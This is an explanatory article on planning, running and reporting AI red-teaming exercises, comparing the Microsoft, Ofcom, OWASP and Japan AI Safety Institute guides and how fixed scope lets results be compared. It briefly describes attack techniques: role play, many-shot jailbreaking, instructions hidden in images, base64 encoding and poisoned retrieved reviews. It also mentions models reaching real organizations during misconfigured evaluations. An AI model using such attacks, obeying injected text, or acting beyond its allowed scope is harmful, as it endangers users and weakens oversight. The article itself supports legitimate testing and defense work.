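# Planning, testing and reporting in AI red-teaming exercises, and how defined scope lets results be compared over time

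## What an AI red-teaming exercise is and where its three phases come from

An AI red-teaming exercise is an organized, time-limited attempt to make an AI system produce harmful or unwanted behavior, with a stated purpose at the start and a report at the end. The red team writes inputs that might expose the system's faults, records its responses, and passes the findings to whoever can fix it. The name comes from information security, where, according to Microsoft's *What is AI red teaming?*, it refers to systematic attacks that testers mount on an organization's systems to make them more secure.

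Large language models, which generate text in reply to text, widened what red teams test for. Security testers look for ways to break into a system, but a chatbot can do harm without a break-in, for example by giving a patient false medical advice. Practitioners use the term "responsible-AI harms" for harms from what a system says or does to people, such as hate speech, bias or dangerous advice, as distinct from breaches of computer security. Ordinary users can run into these harms by accident. *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024), a discussion paper by the UK's communications regulator, Ofcom, gives the example of Google's AI Overview search feature, which once advised that eating rocks can be healthy. Because users can come across such harms by accident, Microsoft had the red team testing its new Bing search chatbot look at what regular users might encounter as well as what an attacker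 might do.

### A worked example

In a fictional case from Ofcom's paper, a social media service used mainly by children is considering adding a chatbot that produces text and images. Another company developed the base model, the general-purpose model on which the chatbot runs. The service builds an application on top of that model. Such an application typically adds a user interface, content filters and a system prompt (standing instructions given to the language model before the user writes anything). Application developers often test their own product even when the model's developer has already tested the model, because the risks depend on who will use the product and for what.

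The service assembles a red team from its own employees and an outside expert in child safety and eating disorders. The team then settles the scope, a written statement of the system version, access route, harms, testers, methods, effort and limits. Here, the team agrees on a definition of eating-disorder content and which disorders to cover. It then invents personas, including a child who comes across such material while reading about exercise and another who already has an eating disorder and searches for code words. Team members write prompts by hand and use a language model to turn them into 10,000 variations, which they enter into the chatbot.

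A judge, which can be a person or a program, then decides which replies count as harmful. In Ofcom's case, the judge is a set of text and image classifiers, programs that sort content into categories. The team uses the judge's decisions to calculate an attack success rate, the share of attempts judged to have produced the targeted harm under a stated way of counting. If 400 of the 10,000 prompts produced eating-disorder content, the rate would be 4 percent. The team also calculates separate rates for each type of content and each technique. It finds that the chatbot is weaker on images than on text, and especially weak against role play, where the prompt asks the model to answer as a character.

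The service responds with mitigations (changes meant to reduce a harm), in this case new filters on incoming prompts and stronger filters on outgoing images. One complete pass of testing is a round. If the service tested the same chatbot again with the filters in place, it would have a second round and a second rate. Whether the difference between the two rates is meaningful depends on what else changed between the rounds.

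Ofcom estimated that this imaginary exercise would take a team of 12 a total of 143 person-days. Running the attacks takes 55 of those days. Assembling the team, setting the scope and writing scenarios take 43, and analysis and reporting take 45, so well over half the work happens before or after the attacks.

### Finding a harm and measuring it

Suppose a tester persuades a pharmacy chatbot, on the ninth try, to recommend a dangerous dose. The team has discovered a harm but doesn't know how often it occurs. To find out, the team might write 500 questions about doses, ask them all under the same settings, have the same judge mark every answer, and count 15 dangerous ones, or 3 percent. Systematic measurement means running a defined set of tests like this under fixed conditions to estimate how often a harm occurs. Microsoft's *Planning red teaming for large language models (LLMs) and their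 applications* distinguishes discovering harms from measuring them, and warns against treating individual examples as a metric of how pervasive a harm is.

The tester's own tally, one success in nine, can't be treated as a rate, because good testers don't sample evenly. Ofcom describes red teamers who notice that one kind of prompt is working and use more prompts like it, which is what they should do if the aim is to find faults. Their tally therefore reflects the testers' skill as well as the system's weakness.

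Fixed tests can only catch problems their designers thought to include. In a paper covered by SC Media, Microsoft's red team argued that red teaming handles new kinds of harm better than safety benchmarks, which put the same prompts to every model. The paper's case study combined a language model with speech-to-text and text-to-speech tools to automate a scam, which would be hard to test with a benchmark.

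Even with a fixed set of prompts, the success rate depends on how the team counts. Language models produce their replies partly at random, so a prompt that fails once may succeed later. The *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes guidance on software security, therefore recommends trying each prompt several times. If a prompt gets through only on its fifteenth attempt, its success rate is 100 percent when the team counts prompts and about 7 percent (1 in 15) when it counts attempts.

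A team that switches human or automated judges between rounds can also raise or lower its attack success rate without changing the system. One expert told Ofcom that human reviewers often reach a saturation point after 20 hours of looking at content. A model developer recalled a classifier that mistook belly buttons for sexual content, and an earlier Ofcom study found that one popular tool misidentified 87 percent of the true hate speech in a test dataset.

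### Security testing before chatbots

Many guides divide an exercise into planning, testing and reporting. This division appeared in computer security guidance well before today's chatbots. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008) as Special Publication 800-115 to advise US federal agencies on testing the security of their computer systems. Three consecutive chapters cover the phases in order: "Security Assessment Planning", "Security Assessment Execution" and "Post-Testing Activities".

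FutureLearn, an online course provider, teaches the guide as a three-phase model. In a NIST bulletin summarizing the guide, Radack calls the phases planning, conducting and evaluating. Labels for the last phase vary, but the chapter's headings show that it covers recommending mitigations, reporting, and then remediation, which is the actual fixing. The guide also describes penetration testing, in which testers try to break into a system, as a four-stage process where the attack stage loops back to the earlier discovery stage. So even in 2008, the three-phase model was one convenient way among others to divide the work.

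Two of the guide's ideas are important for comparing results. Scarfone and colleagues recommend a repeatable, documented method, partly so that new staff can take over. They also say that assessment results help determine whether security controls are effective over time, which is what a second round of AI red teaming tries to find out.

It is less clear whether later authors took their phases directly from this document. OWASP presents AI red teaming as an extension of established security practice, but also explains what that practice lacks. A conventional red team can aim at a well-defined compromise, such as stealing a domain administrator's credentials, which either happens or doesn't. With a generative model, the result is often a frequency, so planners have to decide in advance what counts as a harmful reply and how many are too many. A plan borrowed unchanged from network security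 would not include either decision.

### How four guides divide the work

The table below compares Microsoft's guide, Ofcom's paper and OWASP's guide with a guide from Japan's government-backed AI Safety Institute. The institute's guide splits its three phases into fifteen steps.

| Guide | Planning | Testing | Analysis and reporting | Fixing and retesting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | "Before testing" | "During testing" | "After each round of testing" | Mitigation is separate work; later rounds test the product with and without it |
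| Japan AI Safety Institute | Planning and preparation | Planning and conducting attacks | Reporting results and developing improvement plans | Inside the last phase, which includes follow-up |
| Ofcom | Stage 1: team, objectives, scenarios | Stage 2: running the attacks | Stage 3: analyzing and scoring | Stage 4: acting on results; a new assessment after each major change |
| OWASP | Activities 1–3: scoping, resources, scheduling | Activity 4: execution | Activities 5–7: report, debrief, corrections | Activities 8–11: handover for remediation, postmortem, retest, retest report |

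Much of this is the same work under different names. Microsoft's "before testing", Ofcom's first stage and OWASP's first three activities all cover choosing the target and preparing people and tools. The boundaries between phases differ slightly. For instance, Ofcom counts writing scenarios as planning, while the Japanese guide puts planning attacks in its second phase.

OWASP's use of the word "phase" can mislead, because its guide also has a "blueprint" whose four phases (model, implementation, system and runtime) are layers of the thing being tested. They range from the model by itself to the finished product in use. A team could plan, test and report on each layer separately.

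The main disagreement is over where an exercise ends. Ofcom calls acting on the results a fundamental part of the process, and reports that some firms skip it because they are eager to deploy. Yet Ofcom's cost estimate for its fictional case leaves out new safeguards as "a consequential cost, rather than part of the red teaming exercise itself". OWASP lists retesting as an activity but notes that other teams usually make the repairs. Microsoft treats mitigation as separate work that red teaming informs.

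It probably matters little which department makes the repair or whose budget pays for it, but without retesting nobody knows whether the repair worked. Ofcom cites 2023 research by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources. OpenAI and Google had reportedly strengthened the safeguards on their chatbots, but five months after the announcements NewsGuard found the chatbots generating false narratives to the same degree as before, so an exercise that ended with the announcements would have wrongly recorded the fixes as successful.

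### A convention without a binding standard

No general rule requires three phases. NIST wrote its 2008 guideline for federal agencies and made it optional for other organizations. Ofcom states that its paper is not formal guidance, and Microsoft cautions that its recommendations won't suit every scenario. In 2024 Ofcom found no industry-agreed standard for red teaming. Some developers it met were wary of a prescriptive standard because it might lock in a single approach while the field is still young.

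An international document is in preparation. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 7*, numbered TS 42119-7, is a project of the two bodies that issue most international technical standards, and it deals specifically with red teaming. Its scope covers:

- terminology, risks, objectives and routes of attack;
- methods for planning and executing an assessment;
- procedures for documenting and reporting the findings;
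- advice on fitting red teaming into the life cycle of an AI system.

The ISO/IEC project reflects the familiar division into planning, testing and reporting. It entered the committee's work program on April 15, 2025. In late August 2026, DIN, the German standards body, still listed it as an approved work item, which is an early stage. The scope describes the content as guidance, so publication alone would not make the phases compulsory.

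ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2* (2025), on applying existing software-testing standards to AI, came out in November 2025. Part 8 of the same series, on systems that generate text from text prompts, will build on the red-teaming part and has reached a working-group draft. Singapore proposed Part 8, and IDM's *Singapore pushes global GenAI testing benchmark* (2026) reported that the responsible committee was considering it at its April 2026 meeting.

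Buyers may agree on common expectations before the committees do. OWASP has since issued criteria for choosing a red-teaming vendor. According to Help Net Security's *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder* (2026), OWASP favors vendors with reproducible multi-turn evaluations and tells buyers to demand transparent metrics. These criteria concern the quality of a vendor's evidence, which following a sequence of phases can't guarantee.

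### Why a finding carries a date

The findings of a red-teaming exercise describe one configuration of a system as tested on stated dates. The configuration includes the model version, the system prompt, the filters and any data the application can reach. Developers change all of these, often without renaming the product. Ofcom notes that each adjustment to a model alters the likelihood of harmful content, so it advises a new assessment after every major development, including before and after adding safety measures.

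Connected data are the easiest part to overlook. OWASP describes an application that retrieves and summarizes customer reviews. An attacker posts a review containing a phishing link, the application retrieves it, and the link appears in the summary, even though the model and system prompt have not changed since the day before. A clean test result from that day still holds for the reviews stored at the time, but it offers little assurance about the new review.

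Attack methods also change. Ofcom gives the example of many-shot jailbreaking, a technique Anthropic identified. The attacker fills one long prompt with invented exchanges in which an assistant answers harmful questions, then puts the real question at the end. The attack became practical as models became able to accept much longer inputs. A red team unaware of it could have tested a vulnerable model thoroughly and still missed the weakness.

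An old finding can still serve as a baseline if the team recorded the configuration and the method. Suppose the attack success rate falls from 4 percent in one report to 2 percent in the next. If the developer added a filter between the two rounds, the filter may explain the drop. But if the team also wrote new prompts, or the developer moved to a newer model, either change could explain it too. Ofcom warns that bespoke prompts make results hard to compare even between two exercises in the same organization.

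## Microsoft's guide: before, during and after a round of testing

Microsoft's planning guide is for teams that want to find responsible-AI harms in applications they build on large language models. Microsoft tests the models it hosts for customers and supplies content filters with them, but still advises customers to run their own exercises. Most of the guide covers decisions to make before anyone writes a prompt. The guide's main aim is to uncover as many kinds of harm as possible, which sometimes conflicts with comparing one round with the next.

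### Before testing: who takes part

Microsoft recommends a mixed group of testers. Domain experts know what a harmful answer looks like in their field, so a team testing a chatbot for health care providers would include medical experts. People with an adversarial mindset and experience in security testing look for ways around the safeguards. Ordinary users who had no part in building the product can find problems its developers wouldn't think to look for.

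Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) give further reasons for this mix in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, which describes the work of Microsoft's AI red team. They think harmful content is probably worse when a well-meaning user triggers it by accident than when an attacker extracts it on purpose. Their team has therefore posed as users in distress, including one who had lost a loved one and one who expressed an intent to self-harm. They also use domain experts as judges, because a language model can usually recognize hate speech in another model's output but is less reliable on medicine or cybersecurity.

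Coordinators then assign testers particular harms to test for. A security expert might look for jailbreaks (prompts that bypass a model's safety training) or try to make the application reveal its system prompt. Once the application has a user interface, coordinators can assign testers to features instead, so that every part of the product is tested. Each tester receives written instructions covering the purpose of the round, how to access the product, what to look for, how long to spend, how to record results and whom to ask for help. Testers who imitate ordinary use may need less time than those who mount attacks.

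In July 2026, Microsoft's *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* announced gifts to 18 university labs on six continents and a network of outside specialists who can join the company's exercises. The specialists cover languages, cultures and technical fields that Microsoft's own staff may not know well. Outside testers should widen the range of problems a round can find, although a team may struggle to get the same specialists back for the next one.

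### Before testing: what to test

An application runs on a base model, so the team can test at least two targets. Testers usually reach the base model through an API endpoint, an address where software sends requests. Microsoft recommends testing the application through its user interface, and as much as possible through the production interface, which real customers use. It also suggests testing both targets before and after adding mitigations.

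This makes four possible tests, and the results of some pairs are easier to compare than others. Suppose the pharmacy chatbot's team runs the same prompts through the application with its output filter off, then on. The filter is the only planned difference, so it probably explains any large drop in dangerous answers. If the team instead compares the bare model with the finished application, the system prompt, interface and filter all change at once. The drop might be larger, but the team couldn't tell which change caused it.

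Some mitigations are hard to switch off for testing. Microsoft's *Overview of responsible AI practices for Azure OpenAI models* divides mitigations into four layers: the model's training, the safety filters, the application's system prompt and design, and the information given to users about the product. An application team can disable a filter or restore an old system prompt, but to test the effect of new training it needs the earlier model, which the model's developer may have withdrawn.

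In its training material, Microsoft tells teams to repeat the exercise even after a small change, such as an edit to the system prompt, because nobody can predict without testing how the model's replies will change.

### Before testing: from open-ended to guided

Microsoft advises starting with open-ended testing, in which testers document any problematic content they find. If coordinators asked only for examples of specific harms, testers could miss harms the coordinators had not thought of. The team then turns the findings into a list of harms with definitions and examples.

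In later rounds, testers use this list for guided testing. They probe for the known harms, check whether mitigations stop them, and add any new harms they find. Coordinators decide which harms to test first, based partly on each harm's severity and where it is likely to surface.

Microsoft followed roughly this sequence with Bing Chat, its first product to use OpenAI's GPT-4 model. The work began after Microsoft learned of GPT-4 in October 2022, according to a case study in *What is Red Teaming?* (2023) by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which Microsoft belongs. To identify as many risks as possible, more than 20 Microsoft experts from fields including law, policy, engineering and security probed the raw model without any Microsoft mitigations.

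As Bing Chat matured, more than 50 experts tested the application with its mitigations in place. They worked in weekly sprints, each focused on that week's priority features and risks. They had a list of risks from the first round, but they found new ones, and Microsoft changed its priorities to investigate them.

The sequence worked well for finding problems, but comparing the number found in the two rounds would have been a poor way to judge the mitigations, because the target, the testers and their instructions had also changed.

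### Before testing: what to record

For each example, Microsoft suggests recording the date, the input, the output (as a description or screenshot) and, if available, a unique identifier so that someone can reproduce the example later. A shared spreadsheet is often enough. Microsoft warns against asking for so much data that testers feel overwhelmed.

These suggested fields are enough to document a problem but not to compare results later, because they leave out the model version, the system prompt and the filter settings. The date can partly make up for this if the developer logs every change to the system. The guide also has no instruction to log failed attempts. A tester who records six harmful replies might have sent 10 prompts or 300, and without the total nobody can calculate an attack success rate.

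Bullwinkel and colleagues use a fuller structure for their own findings, recording the system, the actor the testers imitated, the tactics and techniques, the procedure, the weakness that caused the failure and the failure's likely impact. In one case they tested a model that accepts images and text. The actor was an adversarial user, and the procedure was to place written malicious instructions over an image and send it to the model. The model usually refused the same kind of request in typed text but often complied when it came in an image. Another tester could repeat the test more easily from this record than from a screenshot of the harmful reply alone.

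Microsoft recommends the shared spreadsheet partly because testers can read one another's examples, which gives them ideas and helps them avoid duplicates. If one tester discovers that role play works, several others may soon try it. The team will understand that weakness much better, but the number of role-play examples on the sheet will partly reflect how quickly the idea spread.

### During testing and after each round

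The guide's advice for the testing itself is brief. Microsoft tells coordinators to stay on standby, help with instructions and access problems, watch progress on the spreadsheet, and send reminders. This work affects how people can interpret the findings. If the only tester assigned to self-harm content is locked out for half the session, the spreadsheet will show few self-harm examples, and a reader could easily take that as a sign that the model handles the topic safely. Coordinators can prevent this by noting the lost hours alongside the results.

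After each round, Microsoft recommends sending a short report to the people responsible for the product. It should contain:

- the top issues that the testers identified;
- a link to the raw data;
- a preview of the testing plan for upcoming rounds;
- an acknowledgment of the red teamers;
- any other relevant information.

The report should also state which endpoints the team tested. The application's filter might block a harmful reply from the base model's endpoint, and its system prompt or connected data might lead the model to give a harmful reply where the base model gave a harmless one. If the team hasn't tested the production endpoint, Microsoft advises it to consider doing so in a later round.

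An endpoint's name doesn't fully identify a configuration, so a team that wants to compare rounds could put the model version, system prompt and filter settings under "other relevant information". The team will need these details when it writes the second report, even though few readers would notice if the first left them out.

### Finding harms first, then measuring them

Two pieces of Microsoft's advice seem to conflict. Teams should test their product with and without mitigations to assess how well the mitigations work, but they should also warn readers of their report not to treat examples as a measure of how common a harm is. If examples can't measure that, comparing two sets of them seems unlikely to show that the harm has become rarer.

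Microsoft's guide recommends adding systematic measurement after an initial round of manual red teaming, because manual red teaming may not be enough to assess a mitigation.

Manual testing after a mitigation is still useful, because a single harmful reply proves that the mitigation doesn't block everything. A round without any harmful replies is much weaker evidence that the mitigation works, since the testers may have had too little time or missed the prompt that would have defeated it.

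Microsoft's overview shows how to go from finding one example of a harm to measuring how often it occurs. It sets out four stages: identify, measure, mitigate and operate. Red teaming belongs to the first stage, which produces a prioritized list of harms. In the pharmacy example, the dangerous dose that one tester obtained would go on this list, and the 500 questions would then give a first rate of 3 percent. If the developer added a filter and the team asked the same questions under the same settings, with the same definition of a dangerous answer, it might count 5 dangerous answers, or 1 percent.

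The second count is evidence about the filter because the questions, settings and definition stayed the same. The result applies to these 500 questions, and customers may ask different ones. Judging whether a drop is large enough to be meaningful requires statistics. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) examines when attack success rates count as measurements of safety at all.

Microsoft advises teams to start by measuring harms manually. When a developer is trying to reduce a specific harm, people can keep checking a small set of inputs until the harm no longer appears. Automated measurement then covers more inputs and can catch a harm that returns after a later update, while people spot-check the automated judgments. Microsoft also recommends measuring severity, since a filter might make bad answers less dangerous without reducing their number.

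According to the Frontier Model Forum, the Bing Chat team used examples from the weekly sprints as seeds for larger measurement datasets.

Microsoft's *AI Red Teaming Agent* describes a tool that, despite its name, mostly automates the measurement of known risks. It starts with a curated set of harmful requests, disguises them with techniques such as writing the text backward, and sends them to the application. A language model then judges the replies. The tool calculates an attack success rate, which teams can track over time.

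Microsoft warns that the model judging the replies can mark a harmless one as harmful, and recommends reviewing the results before acting on them. Microsoft also notes that the tool's runs represent only adversarial users. The pharmacy team could therefore learn little from a falling rate about how often customers with innocent questions get dangerous answers. To find out, the team would need a separate set of ordinary questions.

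### How better discovery makes comparison harder

For an exercise with several rounds, Microsoft suggests considering whether to give testers new assignments each round. Switching assignments brings new perspectives to each harm and helps testers stay creative, but they need time to learn the new instructions. Microsoft also tells teams to keep adding new harms to the list. Both practices are good ways to find problems, but they change the conditions between rounds.

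Suppose six testers find 40 harmful replies across five kinds of harm. The developer then adds a filter, coordinators rotate the testers, and the list of harms grows to eight. In the next round, the testers find 45 harmful replies. The filter may have failed, or it may have worked well while new perspectives and the three added harms raised the total.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), red-teaming results can vary significantly with the team's composition and instructions, the number of attack rounds and the model's access to tools.

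Keeping each tester on the same harm wouldn't solve the problem either, because testers improve with practice. Someone who has spent a week on dosage questions may break a safer system faster than they broke the original, so manual rounds are never exact repeats.

A team can still rotate testers if it saves the successful attacks from the first round as a replay set. It can rerun those attacks unchanged after the mitigation while the rotated testers look for new problems. It should count the replay results separately from the new findings, and the original five harms separately from the three new ones. The identifiers and saved inputs that Microsoft recommends would help a team assemble the replay set.

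Replaying old attacks can make a mitigation look better than it is, because the developer may have blocked little more than their exact wording. The rotated testers provide a check. If every old attack fails but new testers produce the same harm within an hour, the mitigation was too narrow.

The same approach works for measurement sets. Microsoft's overview encourages teams to refine their metrics and inputs as they learn more. If the pharmacy team adds 200 harder questions to its original 500, it should still report the rate on the original 500. Otherwise, the harder questions could hide an improvement.

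### Lessons from testing over 100 products

Bullwinkel and colleagues draw on more than 80 operations that Microsoft's AI red team conducted on over 100 products between 2021 and October 2024. They describe their own work and don't test their methods against alternatives, so their paper is stronger evidence of the kinds of failure that occur than of the best way to organize an exercise.

One of Microsoft's eight lessons is that AI red teaming is different from safety benchmarking, and the company gives the two jobs to different teams. Partner teams run standard safety datasets such as DecodingTrust and Toxigen. The red team tailors its tests to particular applications and looks for harms that no dataset covers yet. Red teaming takes much more human effort than running a benchmark, but the harms it uncovers may become the basis for new benchmarks.

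Another lesson is that responsible-AI harms are common but difficult to measure. When a prompt produces a harmful reply, the team may not know why it worked or which other prompts would work too. People may also disagree about whether the reply was harmful, so judges need a detailed policy. Traditional security flaws are usually easier to reproduce and assess. In one operation, the team found that an outdated component in a video-processing application might let an attacker reach internal resources. The developer updated the component and isolated it from the network. A tester could check that repair by resending the malicious file.

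Red teaming sometimes overlaps with measurement. To look for gender bias in an image generator, the team wrote prompts about people such as a secretary and a boss without giving their genders. It sent each prompt 50 times and labeled the genders in the images by hand. This gave the proportion of each gender for each prompt, so the team was measuring a harm as well as looking for it. The team also uses PyRIT, Microsoft's open-source red-teaming software, to run tests at scale and estimate how likely a failure is, but it still wants people to set priorities and define new harms.

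*Lessons from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* recommends planning a round by starting with the harm a product could do and working backward to the attacks that might cause it. It suggests trying simple attacks first, because they often work as well as mathematically sophisticated ones and real attackers are more likely to use them. It also advises matching the attacks to the model's abilities. A small model may not understand instructions in base64, an encoding that turns data into strings of letters and digits, so testing it with encoded attacks would probably waste time. If the developer later switches to a larger model, the team should reconsider encoded attacks, because the new model may understand the instructions and follow them.

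Microsoft expects the work to continue indefinitely. It recommends repeated cycles of red teaming and mitigation, which it used on its Phi-3 models, to make attacks more costly. It warns that a mitigation can introduce new risks, which is a reason to keep some open-ended testing in later rounds even when their main purpose is to check a fix.

The volume of testing has grown since then. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026), the red team conducted more than 100 operations in 2025. Microsoft still treats identifying, measuring and mitigating risks as separate steps, but it describes moving from point-in-time assessments toward continuous governance. It also released an open-source tool, ASSERT, that turns written policies for AI agents into repeatable tests.

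More repeatable tests should help a team compare its own rounds, but they don't give different organizations a common way to describe their testing. Bullwinkel and colleagues list how to develop one as an open question. They offer their own structure for recording attacks as a starting point and encourage other teams to adopt only the parts that suit them, because a single framework is often too restrictive.

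## The Japan AI Safety Institute's guide: fifteen steps and the documents they produce

Microsoft's suggested records fit in a shared spreadsheet and a short report. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025) involves much more paperwork. It divides an exercise into fifteen steps, from a proposal that goes to management to a check on whether the fixes worked. The documents preserve details that a later round needs, including the system's configuration and the exact steps of each attack, though a small team might find them excessive.

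The Japan AI Safety Institute published the guide in September 2024 and released version 1.10 on March 31, 2025. The institute still listed this version as the latest in August 2026.

For the revision, the institute ran an exercise on an internal system that a company's employees use for security work. When an employee types a question, the application searches a database of company documents and a language model writes an answer from the question and the search results, a design called retrieval-augmented generation. The institute then added an annex explaining each step and a set of sample documents in Japanese. One of these, the Japan AI Safety Institute's *AIセーフティに関するレッドチーミング手法ガイド* (2025), is the final report on the exercise.

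### Who takes part

The development and provision manager, who is responsible for building and running the system, sits on a project team with senior executives. The red team includes attack planners, who design and carry out the attacks, and specialists such as data scientists or, for a medical chatbot, doctors and pharmacists. Staff from information security, information systems and risk management join at certain steps.

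The Japan AI Safety Institute requires attack planners to be independent of the manager. A manager with a release date to meet might prefer a shorter list of attacks or a less critical report. The manager still supplies information about the system and checks the red team's report for factual errors.

According to the Japan AI Safety Institute, the project team in its exercise had six members and the red team had eight, five of whom planned and carried out the attacks. Three more people came from information security, information systems and risk management. The sample schedule covers four months.

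### Steps 1 to 3: proposal, resources and plan

In step 1, the manager, the information security department or the information systems department writes a proposal. It covers the purpose of the exercise, the target system, the schedule, the team and the estimated cost. If management approves the proposal, the organization forms the red team.

In step 2, the manager secures the budget, people and tools. An organization without enough expertise can hire a third party to plan and carry out the attacks. The Japan AI Safety Institute recommends a contract that sets rules for confidential information, prohibits subcontracting and allows audits.

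In step 3, the red team writes the plan, which should cover everything from step 4 to step 15. The team therefore has to think about how it will check fixes before it has found any problems. If it leaves that until the end, it may not have saved the information needed for a second round.

### What the plan has to settle

The attack planners start with diagrams of the system and its network, and trace how information moves into and out of the model to learn what a harmful output could affect. If answers only appear on an employee's screen, a bad answer might mislead that employee. If another program automatically runs commands that the model writes, a bad answer could shut down the whole system.

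The planners then find out how the organization gets its model. The guide lists five arrangements:

- the organization developed the model itself;
- it took another organization's model and fine-tuned it (trained it further for a particular use);
- it runs an open-source model as released;
- it runs an open-source model that it has fine-tuned;
- it sends requests to a model that another organization operates.

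Testers of a commercial model usually can't see its training data or internal parameters, may receive only partial logs, and must stay within the provider's limits on the number of requests. The provider may also update the model between rounds, so the plan should state the exact version.

Next, the planners list the existing defenses, such as the model's safety training and filters on prompts and replies. They also collect the system prompt, the settings used for requests, and the results of any red teaming by other organizations. The Japan AI Safety Institute includes this information mainly to help planners design attacks, but it can also serve as the baseline for a later comparison if someone keeps a dated copy.

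The plan also sets how much the testers know about the system:

- In black-box testing, they know nothing about its internal structure, which comes closest to the position of an outside attacker.
- In white-box testing, they have detailed knowledge of its structure and design, so they can tailor attacks to particular defenses.
- In gray-box testing, they have part of this information.

A team can use different levels for different components, such as testing a commercial model as a black box and its own application as a white box. Testers' knowledge of a system affects what they find. If black-box testers found two weaknesses in the pharmacy chatbot and white-box testers later found six, the chatbot might have become less safe, or the later testers might have found more because they knew where to look.

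The institute treats gray-box testing as a special case of white-box testing for planning purposes. This is convenient, but it means a record marked "white-box" could describe testers who read only the system prompt or testers who saw everything. A list of the information testers received would be more useful to the next team.

The red team also chooses where to test. Testing in production gives the most realistic results, but attacks can slow the service down. If the system learns from what users type, attacks can also damage it in ways that are hard to undo. It is safer to test in a staging environment, which imitates production, or a development environment, where engineers build the system, but the results may differ from those in production.

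The access point is where an attack enters. An outsider might come in over the internet, an employee or contractor might attack from an office, and an administrator might attack from inside a data center. At this stage, the red team only lists the possible access points, and it later chooses among them for each attack.

Finally, the team decides how much proof it needs that an attack works. It can point out that the attack might succeed, gather evidence that it probably would, or carry it out in full. Two rounds with different standards of proof will produce different numbers of "successful" attacks even if the system stays the same.

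### Steps 4 and 5: preparing the environment and knowing when to stop

In step 4, the red team and the manager prepare the test environment. The red team obtains the accounts, access rights and logs it needs, and notifies the people responsible for any systems the attacks might affect. The notice covers the content of the exercise, its likely impact and the schedule.

The red team may also ask for temporary changes to monitoring, because a burst of attacks can flood a detection system with alerts. These changes are part of the configuration, so the team should record them.

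In step 5, the red team confirms the escalation flow, which sets out whom to contact and what to do if something goes wrong. An organization can use its existing procedure for security incidents. The Japan AI Safety Institute wants the parties to agree on the damage they expect, the criteria for stopping or continuing, and how to restore the system. They should also prepare for a real attack during the exercise, which staff could mistake for part of the test. If the testers find an urgent weakness, they should share it at once, without waiting for the report.

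The test environment needs technical limits as well as written ones, such as restricted network access and accounts with few permissions, because a list of permitted targets can't block a connection to anything else. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had reached real organizations during misconfigured evaluations. Someone should check that the technical limits work before the first attack, and step 4 is a natural time to do so. The stopping criteria from step 5 are still necessary in case a limit fails.

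### Step 6: describing the risks

In step 6, the team writes risk scenarios, which describe where a threat could arise and what harm it could do. The attack planners identify weak points. Data scientists and security staff judge how feasible an attack would be and how far its effects might spread. The manager, domain experts and risk management staff consider the damage to the business and its users. The step produces a list of risk scenarios with ratings.

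Before writing the scenarios, the team decides how strict the system needs to be on each aspect of safety. In the exercise, the Japan AI Safety Institute set a high standard for controlling toxic output. But because the employees worked in security, the system was supposed to answer some questions about hacking. It was not supposed to provide harmful information unrelated to their work, such as information about chemical or biological weapons. Anyone judging the replies would need to know this, because an answer about hacking might be acceptable here but a failure in a public chatbot.

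The team set a low standard for fairness because employees used the system for internal research and its answers didn't go directly to customers. The team would have to reconsider that standard if the company opened the system to the public.

The exercise had seven risk scenarios:

- A malicious prompt makes the system depart from its intended behavior and leak confidential information.
- Someone adds false data to the document database.
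- An attacker overloads the system until it stops working.
- Improper inputs lead to harmful replies.
- A mismatch in access rights lets employees see documents they aren't allowed to read.
- An administrator uploads a document that users shouldn't see.
- Garbled or mistaken inputs make the output unstable.

Some of these can happen without an attacker. An administrator can upload the wrong document, and an employee can come across it while asking an ordinary question.

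The Japan AI Safety Institute suggests setting priorities by rating feasibility and impact from 1 to 3 each and adding the two numbers. A total of 5 or 6 is high priority and calls for action in the current system. A total of 3 or 4 is medium priority, so the organization can act now or wait until it next replaces the system. A total of 2 is low priority and requires no action in the current system. Organizations can use another method instead.

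The team postponed the scenario about mismatched access rights. It had lowered the scenario's feasibility rating because the environment didn't manage access rights. Since the team wrote down its reason, a later team can tell that nobody tested this scenario and can check whether the reason still applies.

### Step 7: turning risks into attacks

In step 7, the attack planners turn each risk scenario into one or more attack scenarios. An attack scenario specifies the environment, the access point and the combination of methods that an attacker might use. The planners consider how an attack could get past the input checks, obtain a harmful output from the model, and get that output past the output checks.

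For example, a chatbot with access to personnel records might reveal one employee's confidential details to someone else. Planners would check whether the database contains more personal information than it needs. They would then test whether the model reveals the details to an attacker posing as an employee, and whether the output filter lets the reply through.

Separating these points makes it easier to interpret a second round. Suppose the model produced the details in both rounds, but a new output filter blocked them in the second. If the team recorded only that the attack had failed, it might think the model had improved, when it was the filter that stopped the attack.

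The institute's team wrote three attack scenarios for each of the seven risks, or 21 in all. It ran 18, leaving out the three that dealt with access rights.

Most teams won't have time to run every scenario. The Japan AI Safety Institute tells them to set priorities according to the time and budget available, and to check for ethical, legal and social problems before proceeding. If they decide not to run a high-risk scenario, they should still document it in the report.

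### Step 8: carrying out the attacks

The attack planners begin step 8 by testing individual prompts that don't depend on the application. Automated tools can send large numbers of them, but the tools often count failed attacks as successes, so experts need to check the promising attacks by hand. In the exercise, the team used about 10,000 inputs at this stage.

The planners use what they learn to write procedures for attacking the whole system. Each procedure sets out the inputs, settings and attack method in enough detail for someone to repeat the attack. The planners then run the procedures and adjust them based on how the system responds.

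The Japan AI Safety Institute reports that its team prepared 70 procedures and ran 61 of them. The other nine presumably belonged to the postponed scenarios. During testing, the team also ran 12 revised procedures and 27 new ones.

| Type of procedure | Number run | Successful or possibly successful |
|---|---|---|
| Prepared in advance | 61 | 4 |
| Revised during testing | 12 | 1 |
| Newly written during testing | 27 | 2 |
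| Total | 100 | 7 |

The overall attack success rate of 7 percent can't be reliably compared with the next round's, because the testers revised or wrote 39 of the procedures during the exercise. Any tester's own tally has the same problem. The 61 prepared procedures would make a better baseline, because another team could run the same set again. Their success rate is also about 7 percent, but the two figures could easily differ in a second round with different additions.

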